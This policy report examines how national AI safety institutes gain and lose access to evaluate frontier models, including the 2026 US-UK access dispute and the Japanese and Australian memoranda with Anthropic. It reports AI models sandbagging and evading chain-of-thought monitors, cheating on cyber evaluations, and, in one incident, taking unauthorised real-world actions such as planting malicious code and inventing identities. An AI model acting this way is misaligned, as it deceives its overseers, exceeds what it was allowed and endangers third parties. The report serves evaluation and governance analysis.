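# How national AI safety institutes outside the US and China can evaluate frontier models they cannot host or inspect

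## National safety institutes and the kinds of access they can have

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on what they can do and what harm they could cause. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan opened one in February 2024. South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, India and France now have comparable bodies, and the European Union's AI Office evaluates models as part of its job as a regulator. Official names vary, and some have changed (Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025), but this report uses "institute" for all of them.

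*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the think tank IAPS, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers, and most of their work concerned evaluations.

To evaluate a model, staff write a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They give the model the software tools the tasks require, run it many times and count how often it succeeds. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can through better prompts, more attempts or more computing time per attempt. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, and its research covers cyber attacks, the strength of a model's safeguards, and whether a model could copy itself or evade human control.

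Japan's institute had not got that far by April 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, it did not have the staff or technical resources to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations. It had mostly published guidance for companies, plus a dataset from the National Institute of Informatics and an automated testing tool from contractors. It was not checking models for backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

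### Middle powers

Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable models. The American companies mostly keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on their own servers. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect the model. Everyone else sends it inputs and receives outputs through an API, an interface that the developer operates and can restrict or close.

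"Middle power" here loosely means a state outside the US and China with some technical and diplomatic weight. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) uses a tighter definition: a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models there. The definition is based on position rather than wealth because a list of rich countries would leave out Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which are all drafting serious AI laws. The paper identifies frontier developers using a threshold from Californian law, 10^26 computing operations in training. Published estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below it.

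The Canadian government sees this differently. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes the country as home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world. The disagreement doesn't matter much for testing, because a Canadian institute needs the cooperation of American companies to find out what the strongest American models can do, whether or not Cohere counts as a frontier company.

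### Who the institutes are and what they can demand

Britain's institute has far more resources than the others. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Japan's Cabinet Office put the British institute's staff at about 200 and the Japanese institute's at 31, including some shared with other agencies. Japan's prime minister has asked for an institute on the British scale, and Japan's roadmap plans for 60 people within a year and 100 within three years. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) tied the Canadian institute's launch to a C$50 million investment in AI safety, and Canada's 2026 strategy commits C$50 million to expanding the institute.

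Australia's institute began work in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, which a senator quoted in AAP's *AI on a budget* complains is modest next to Britain and Canada. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, puts Singapore's institute at around A$11 million a year. For comparison, it notes that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025.

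The evidence on the other institutes is thinner. The starting dates for South Korea, Singapore, France and the EU, and the Korean headcount, come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an anonymous briefing that is less trustworthy than a government page. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reported that India was still consulting on an institute in October 2024.

| Jurisdiction | Start | Staff or money | Can it compel access? |
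|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | About 200 staff; £66m a year | No |
| Japan | February 2024 | 31 staff, growing to 60 | No |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Over 30 staff | No |
| Singapore | May 2024, out of a centre dating from 2022 | About A$11m a year | No |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50m at launch; C$50m for expansion | No |
| Australia | June 2026 | A$29.9m over four years | No |
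| India | After October 2024 | – | No |
| France | January 2025 | – | No |
| Kenya | No institute of its own | – | – |
| EU (AI Office) | May 2024 | – | Yes |

The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists Kenya among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), through which institutes test models together. But Schwab and colleagues name no Kenyan evaluation body. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes building on Kenya's membership by creating a single institute for the whole continent.

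The "No" entry for Britain comes directly from Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), who write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), nobody is required to tell Parliament or the public if a developer refuses. The "No" entries for the other countries rest on Schwab and colleagues, who looked for enforcement powers in general and found that, of eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU had them. Enforcement powers aren't quite the same as a power to demand access, but a body without any couldn't enforce such a demand.

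South Korea is harder to classify. In their chapter on evaluation, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of the country's 2025 AI law among the few binding provisions that apply to model developers, but their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers. Either way, the Korean institute has no enforcement powers.

Governments do have softer ways to influence developers. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires testing of generative AI before release and again after a major model update, though it binds only companies that sell to the government. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". It is unclear how much such guidance would influence a developer in San Francisco.

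### Hosting and inspecting

An institute cannot host a model if it lacks the weights or the computers to run them. It cannot inspect a model if it sees only the inputs and outputs, and not the numbers the model computes in between. Institutes usually face both obstacles with closed American models, but the two have different remedies.

An institute that hosts a model runs the weights on its own machines and can therefore inspect any part of the model. An institute can also inspect a model that stays on the developer's servers, if the developer lets it read the internals through a special interface or at the developer's offices.

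Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one takes a great deal of hardware, so an institute that has the weights may still be unable to host the model. Japan's Cabinet Office contrasts Japan's institute with foreign ones that have dedicated test environments and computing. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* urges that its proposed institute secure advanced computing to evaluate frontier models.

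### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable account of what an outside evaluator might get. It draws on published evaluation reports, existing standards and the research literature, and distinguishes access to the model, which has three levels, from information about the model and time to do the work.

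With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals. This covers a wide range of situations. One is an ordinary account on a public API, which Charnock and colleagues class as no pre-release access at all. If an evaluator with such an account asks for the steps to grow a dangerous pathogen and the model refuses, she learns that the safeguards held against that wording, but not whether the model knows the steps. Limits on the number of queries may stop her from trying enough variations to find out.

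Now suppose the developer gives her pre-release access to a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also switches off the classifiers, the separate filters on inputs and outputs, and lets her read the model's written reasoning. The same question gets an answer a biologist can grade. If the answer is poor, the reasoning may show whether the model could not do better or was deliberately underperforming. She might also get checkpoints, versions saved during training, and see when an ability appeared.

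An evaluator who is given a helpful-only model with its filters off still sees no internals, so this is also black-box access. Testing that model provides no evidence about the safeguards on the public product, so she needs the public version as well to evaluate them. An institute that reports only that it had "black-box access" leaves out most of what a reader would want to know.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, or some ability to change them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, which interfaces usually report as logarithms (log-probabilities). With these, an evaluator can need far fewer samples. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question 1 percent of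 the time. An evaluator who asks 100 times and reads only the replies has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of never seeing that answer. An evaluator with log-probabilities can find this 1 percent probability with a single query. This works well for short answers but much less well for a task that takes the model several hours.

Other grey-box tools include:

- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that the model doesn't show by default, and so gives a better estimate of the most it could do in the wrong hands.
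- Control over sampling, the rule by which the system picks the next token from the probabilities.
- The verdicts of the safety filters on each input and output, which show where a safeguard is close to failing.
- Some of the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes an input.

White-box access gives evaluators all of a model's activations, logits and gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a given internal number changed slightly. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model with their own loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and test the filters separately from the model. They can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of activations that accompanies lying. They can also alter the activations partway through a computation to see whether dangerous behaviour appears that no prompt had produced. Evaluators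 can do all of this without a copy of the weights if the developer's interface allows it.

Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, but the evidence for this comes from open models. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box methods on a closed model, so the case for using them on closed models rests on extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

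### Information and time

The information that matters covers the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can share a little or a lot of each. For test results, the least it can offer is an assurance, such as the statement OpenAI once gave METR, an American evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. The most it can offer is full reports and transcripts, from which an outsider could work out whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test. Even a small disclosure can help. For example, an evaluator who can read the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can check whether it caused a refusal.

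The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators often get far less. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with less than about three weeks mostly reuse existing tests and find the obvious problems. They can't design new tests or rerun the ones that broke. Besides disrupting the developer's schedule, longer access can make the results less accurate, because the model may change during those weeks and customers may not get the version the evaluators tested.

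More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities give more reliable estimates from fewer runs, which helps an evaluator who has little time. But an evaluator with only black-box access to a model may be unable to detect a backdoor, even if she has all the training data.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

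| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, visible reasoning, and filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and filter verdicts | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
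| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, a custom loss function and direct access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for an even larger jump or when the release decision depends on the result.

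AL1 provides more than its description as black-box access with minimal information suggests. It includes the design of the safety filters, which the same scheme classes as "substantial" disclosure, and four weeks of testing, which the Sonnet evaluators did not get. An institute with a week of access to a pre-release API and no helpful-only model falls short of AL1.

Charnock and colleagues also think that developers could clearly provide AL2 today. They point out that companies have already offered most of its parts at one time or another, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes details of their safeguards. The main objection is security. Someone with log-probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture, and an attacker could use a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses. Supervising outsiders also takes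 staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, expiring accounts and access through interfaces. That seems right for most of AL2, but companies that have offered the parts separately may not be willing to offer them all together, to a foreign government, in the weeks before a launch.

### Assurance claims

After evaluating a model, an institute produces an assurance claim, which is a stated conclusion about the model's safety together with the evidence and assumptions it rests on. The British institute's "safety cases" have much the same structure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper about open-weight models, describes them as precise safety claims joined to evidence by a logical argument.

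An institute might claim, for example, that a model with its filters off and £100 of computing per attempt breaks into the institute's test network less than 6 percent of the time. The evidence would be that the model failed in all 50 attempts. If the true success rate were 6 percent or higher, 50 failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time (0.94^50 is about 0.045).

The claim also assumes that the prompts and tools drew out close to the model's best performance, and that the tested version is the one on sale. The £100 matters too. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's view that cyber results should always be read alongside the computing budget used, because low-budget tests can make a model look weaker than it is. An institute with enough money can address this by rerunning the test with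 a larger budget.

Finally, the claim holds only if the model performed as well as it could. A model may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Another 50 attempts of the same kind would do little to rule that out, because a sandbagging model can fail every time.

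## Britain's early access to American models, withdrawn and restored in 2026

Elicitation and sandbagging only become problems once an institute has a model to test. Britain's institute asks developers for access to their models. Asked in Parliament in October 2025 about making such tests compulsory, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that developers took part voluntarily and that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

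### What consent bought

In return, developers get help with security. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* quotes the institute's two stated aims, which are to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their security. In practice, skilled government staff attack a company's safeguards and tell the company what they found.

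According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. They worked with early versions of the safeguards and with data from the classifiers, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. By July 2026 the AI Security Institute was also publishing lessons from attacks on the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own models.

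The public does not know how complete this access was. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it can test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So if the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no access or tested the model and kept the results private.

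The institute has still published substantial results. It tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024. In spring 2026 it ran cyber tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. Some of these tests used cyber ranges, practice networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved range in 3 of 10. One success is enough to show that the model can complete a range, but ten attempts give only a rough success rate, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

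Access to several developers' models also let the institute compare them, which it couldn't have done if it had depended on one developer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* described the GPT-5.5 result as further evidence that cyber ability was rising in several companies' models at about the same time.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The British institute tested the model before launch, and the results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it.

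These tests concerned monitoring. Developers and evaluators read a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", for signs of misbehaviour. This stops working if a model can do its thinking without writing it down, or can control what it writes. The institute ran four tests:

- It gave Astra competition mathematics problems and did not let it write any reasoning. It then estimated Astra's time horizon, the length of problem (in human working time) that the model solves half the time. This was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
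- It told the model to obey some constraint on how it wrote its reasoning. Astra complied in 93 percent of samples and Sol in 48 percent, though control weakened over longer stretches.
- It checked whether people could understand the reasoning. They generally could, but Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often used phrases with no clear meaning.
- It checked whether the interface returned the summaries of the reasoning that customers see. On long simulated cyber attacks, up to 80 percent were missing.

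The institute concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. It made no claim about whether Astra does so, because it hadn't tested that. It had been unable to complete its agentic evaluations, in which the model carries out long tasks with tools. It also warned that the mathematics figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

The institute could run all four tests with black-box access, as long as it could read the raw reasoning as well as the summaries. But it says that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis, and it does not give the number of days.

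OpenAI had gone further in its own tests. It told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. It was frank about this, and its result supports the institute's more cautious one. But on launch day the public had only the developer's own evidence on the question that matters most here, whether the model can escape detection in practice.

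On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's system card had said that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security restrictions. Both can be true because the tests were different, but a customer reading the card on 3 September would have had no indication of what the institute later reported.

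### The directive of June 2026

Until the summer, the institute needed only the developer's consent for early access. That changed after Mythos. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order on screening powerful models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a new clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, describes a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government secure access for up to 30 days before a wider release to "trusted partners".

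In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails. On Friday 12 June, the US government directed the company to limit access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US nationals, which excluded many Anthropic employees. According to the company, the government said it had found a jailbreak, a way for users to get around some of Fable 5's guardrails. Anthropic publicly objected that the jailbreak wasn't serious enough to justify the decision. The White House did not immediately respond to Albergotti, so the public account of the government's reasoning came largely from Anthropic.

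The government partly eased the directive on 26 June and ended it on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. As written, it would have barred British government testers along with all other foreigners. It didn't keep the testers out for long. The institute had tested Mythos 5 by early August, even though Anthropic was offering that model only to selected American organisations.

There was also talk of a "trusted partners" scheme at that summer's G7 meeting. According to Albergotti, the June executive order uses that term for those who receive a model after the American government has had access, so it offers British evaluators less reassurance than it seems to. Whatever the G7 talks produced, it did not protect British access in September.

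The administration did not return these decisions to the companies. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called this trend the "securitisation" of access and cited Anthropic as the public example of what the US government could do.

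### September and October

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted the model to the British institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, notes that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic's launch announcement said that only certain US organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including international ones.

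The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Later in the month, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The report also raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, as Kelly (2026) put it in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

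On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had also helped drive the tougher line in June. Politico's American source was an unnamed senior official, and a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request is therefore well sourced, but no one had confirmed it on the record. The two companies declined to comment and the White House didn't reply.

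It is less clear which models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. According to Stan, Politico also linked the request to Mythos 5.1 and reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

The American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the events of early September, when the British institute tested Astra before its launch on the 3rd, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 the same week without the institute having tested it. The reporting doesn't explain the discrepancy. American agencies may have already finished with Astra, or the request may have reached the companies later than the official implied. Anthropic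 may also have had its own reasons, since it had paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident in the summer (described below).

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that American developers could once more give Britain early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays a fuller account in which the administration restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Butcher calls the original measure an order, whereas Politico and Bloomberg's sources described a request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

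Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept the reversal as fact and say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days.

Since then there have been signs of cooperation, but no public proof of renewed early access. On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the summer's incident, though both used transcripts from before the dispute. The institute's publications up to 26 October include no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Because the government has refused to comment on access, the lack of a published evaluation is weak evidence about whether early access has resumed.

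### The American reason for going first

The senior official gave Politico two reasons. One was that "they're American companies". The other was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners.

The security reason has some merit. A model like Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, so whoever gets it first can look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before anyone else has the same tool. Each additional organisation with access also increases the risk of a leak. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that even the AI companies couldn't stop an adversary state from stealing their models.

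Washington could have cited Britain's own record against it, although there is no sign that it did. In August the institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, Ticong reports, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute no longer leaves internet access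 on by default, and on 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work still to do.

But none of this explains why Britain should wait until American testing is finished. Concern about leaks would justify conditions on how the institute tests. A wish to patch American systems first would justify a head start, but the request was tied to the review, and patching could easily take longer than that.

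### The case for testing in parallel

Narayan seems to have made Britain's case in private, so it has to be inferred from the two countries' earlier practice. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and did so that year with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. As late as July 2026, after the June directive, they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Parallel testing was therefore the existing practice, at least some of the time, and the September request was a departure from it.

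Testing in sequence also takes longer. The American framework allows up to 30 days. If the Americans use all of them and Britain then gets the EU code's four weeks, the developer has to hold back a finished model for about 58 days, compared with 30 if the two countries test together. Competing developers are unlikely to accept the longer delay, so testing in sequence will usually leave Britain with a few days before launch, or none.

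American users also benefit from the British tests. The institute's findings led Anthropic to change safeguards that protect all its customers, and the institute's staff found the misbehaviour in Mythos 5. A second team with different tests will catch some things that the first one misses. It is hard to say how many, because most of the American body's results for the same models are not public.

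A wider disagreement underlies this. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, while Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. The American position may be changing. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

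### What an evaluator loses by coming late

The most obvious loss is the chance to change the product. As Ticong points out, a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix the safeguards before launch. For example, if OpenAI learns before launch that its interface drops up to 80 percent of summaries on long tasks, as it did in the Astra tests, it can repair the interface. If it learns a month after launch, customers who rely on those summaries to monitor the model will have spent that month with summaries missing.

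An institute that waits for access also relies on the developer's claims for longer. After the summer's incident, Anthropic ran simulations in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. The British institute had discovered the original fault and was well placed to check the improvement, but it didn't have access to Mythos 5.1.

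A model's release may not give foreign evaluators access to it. Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted American organisations, so British evaluators couldn't sign up to use it at launch. They could use Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 permits. But a government worried about a stolen or misused model wants to know what it can do without those blocks.

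Late testing still has value because a government needs to know about the models its citizens are already using. The institute published its supply-chain finding, for example, after Astra's release. Some questions, such as how one developer's models compare with another's, can wait a few weeks without much harm, but a judgement about whether a developer should release a model has to come before the release.

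Early testing also has limits, since the institute can't compel a company to share a model or to fix one. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons that the institute's analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

### Whether to rely less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the dispute that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should focus more on work that doesn't need it. They want it to support Britain's market in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers. Inspect, the institute's free testing software, could become the industry standard. Several other national institutes already use it, as do independent evaluators, including American ones. The institute could also help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure,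 and the national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them.

They also want the institute to take on neglected research, such as verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, they think the institute could act as an honest broker in such technical areas. They acknowledge that supporting the assurance market would take the institute beyond its present remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

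RUSI argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find problems such as jailbreaks. An institute that let its early access lapse would have less.

Testing tools also become outdated quickly. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators discover such problems by testing the newest models. If the institute got access to each model months late, Inspect would still work, but the advice that makes it worth adopting would gradually go out of date.

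The reply seems right about the tools, but it doesn't make access more secure. A British law could require developers to share models, as EU law does, but an American company ordered by Washington to withhold them would then have to break either British or American law. If access stops again, the institute could still pursue Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposals, study open-weight models without any developer's permission, and work with its Canadian and Australian partner institutes. But none of this work would show British ministers what an unreleased American model can do.

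## Agreements between developers and institutes in Japan and Australia

Britain's institute got early access to American models on terms that are mostly not public. Japan and Australia have each signed a memorandum with Anthropic, and enough of both memoranda is public to compare them. A memorandum records what two parties intend to do together and is usually not legally binding.

### Japan's memorandum

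Anthropic and Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation on 29 October 2025, the week the company opened its Tokyo office. Only a summary appears to be public, in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), a short notice in Japanese and English. The two sides agreed to exchange information and good practice on methods "for companies to evaluate" the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI models. They will also exchange views on trends and work on tools and benchmarks that other countries could use. (The Japanese version has "common standards" in place of tools and benchmarks.)

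As the summary is worded ("for companies"), the developer evaluates the model. The institute learns how companies run their tests and can suggest improvements, but the summary contains nothing about the institute running tests itself.

At the time, Anthropic similarly described the agreement as collaboration on evaluation methods and monitoring of trends. Five months later, however, when it announced the Australian agreement, Anthropic wrote that it mirrored arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, "where early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view of AI. Read literally, this means that Japan had early access too, but Anthropic may have been loosely describing three rather different arrangements.

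The Japanese evidence favours the loose reading. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, gives the memorandum one short paragraph and mentions no test under it. The report does not omit testing as a rule, since it covers the institute's joint exercises with other institutes and its part in a Singaporean contest to find weaknesses in models. It also says that the British and American institutes work with companies to evaluate models, and that Japan "needs to explore" cooperation on assessments. Confidentiality could explain why the report omits any one test, but an institute already testing unreleased models would be unlikely to describe such cooperation as something still to explore.

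An exchange of methods was arguably the right agreement for Japan in 2025. Its institute couldn't yet run its own evaluations, so it would have gained little from two weeks with an unreleased Claude model. The institute now plans to build a test environment for third-party evaluation and use it to study the misuse of frontier models. It will then need models to test, but the published summary of the memorandum doesn't mention a right of access to any.

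The structure of Japan's institute could also make a deeper agreement harder to reach. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization", spread across several bodies with different rules for managing information. A developer that shares details of an unreleased model will want to know exactly who can read them.

### Australia's memorandum

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) is the full signed text. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 1 April. It covers data centres, start-ups, skills and the public service, and only two clauses deal with safety. Clause 2.1 provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's institute, to promote a shared understanding of emerging capabilities,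 opportunities and risks. In clause 2.2, Anthropic agrees to explore working with Australian universities and research bodies, including on AI safety research.

Clause 2.1, on the evaluation of Anthropic's models, is one item in a list of ways in which the parties "intend to cooperate". Anthropic made a firmer statement about data centres in clause 3.3, where it "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations. Neither clause is binding, because under its closing paragraphs the memorandum has no legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements.

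Anthropic described the agreement more generously, calling work with the institute "central" to the memorandum. It wrote that it would share its findings on model capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". The signed text does not contain the phrase about joint evaluations, although its word "collaborations" is broad enough to include them. The minister, Ayres, more cautiously referred to Anthropic's "intent" to work with the institute on understanding the most advanced capabilities.

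The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released heavily redacted internal papers under freedom-of-information law, and they help explain the gap. Officials told ministers that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", with more detailed arrangements, for instance on AI safety, "possibly negotiated" later. On 13 March a senior official circulated a draft confidentiality deed with the draft memorandum. The released pages don't show whether the deed covers test results and details of models or only the negotiations. Under "What we want" from the meeting with Amodei, the briefing lists Anthropic's investment in Australia, recognition of the signing, and the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society, but it does not list access to models.

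Joint evaluations might therefore rest on a detailed but unpublished agreement, or only on goodwill. Anthropic's public statement still has some value, because refusing a reasonable request would now embarrass the company.

Neither side seems to have published a test carried out under the memorandum. This is only weak evidence of inactivity, because Australia signed before its institute began work, and Fraser (2026), writing on 22 July, described the institute's general manager as recently appointed.

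### The terms side by side

The American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI make a useful comparison. They date from August 2024, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the American institute.)

| | Japan, 2025 (official summary) | Australia, 2026 (signed text) | United States, 2024 (official announcement) |
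|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evaluation methods, good practice, views on trends | "Technical exchanges" on capabilities, opportunities and risks | Research on how to evaluate and reduce risks |
| Joint evaluation | Not mentioned; joint work on tools and benchmarks | Not mentioned, unless "collaborations" includes it | Collaborative research on evaluation; the institute gives feedback on safety |
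| Early access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Major new models, before and after release |
| Depth of access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Time for testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Publication of results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Withdrawal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; no legal effect | Not mentioned |

The Australian column is the only one based on a full text, so its gaps are the most informative. A summary or press announcement can leave out terms the parties agreed to.

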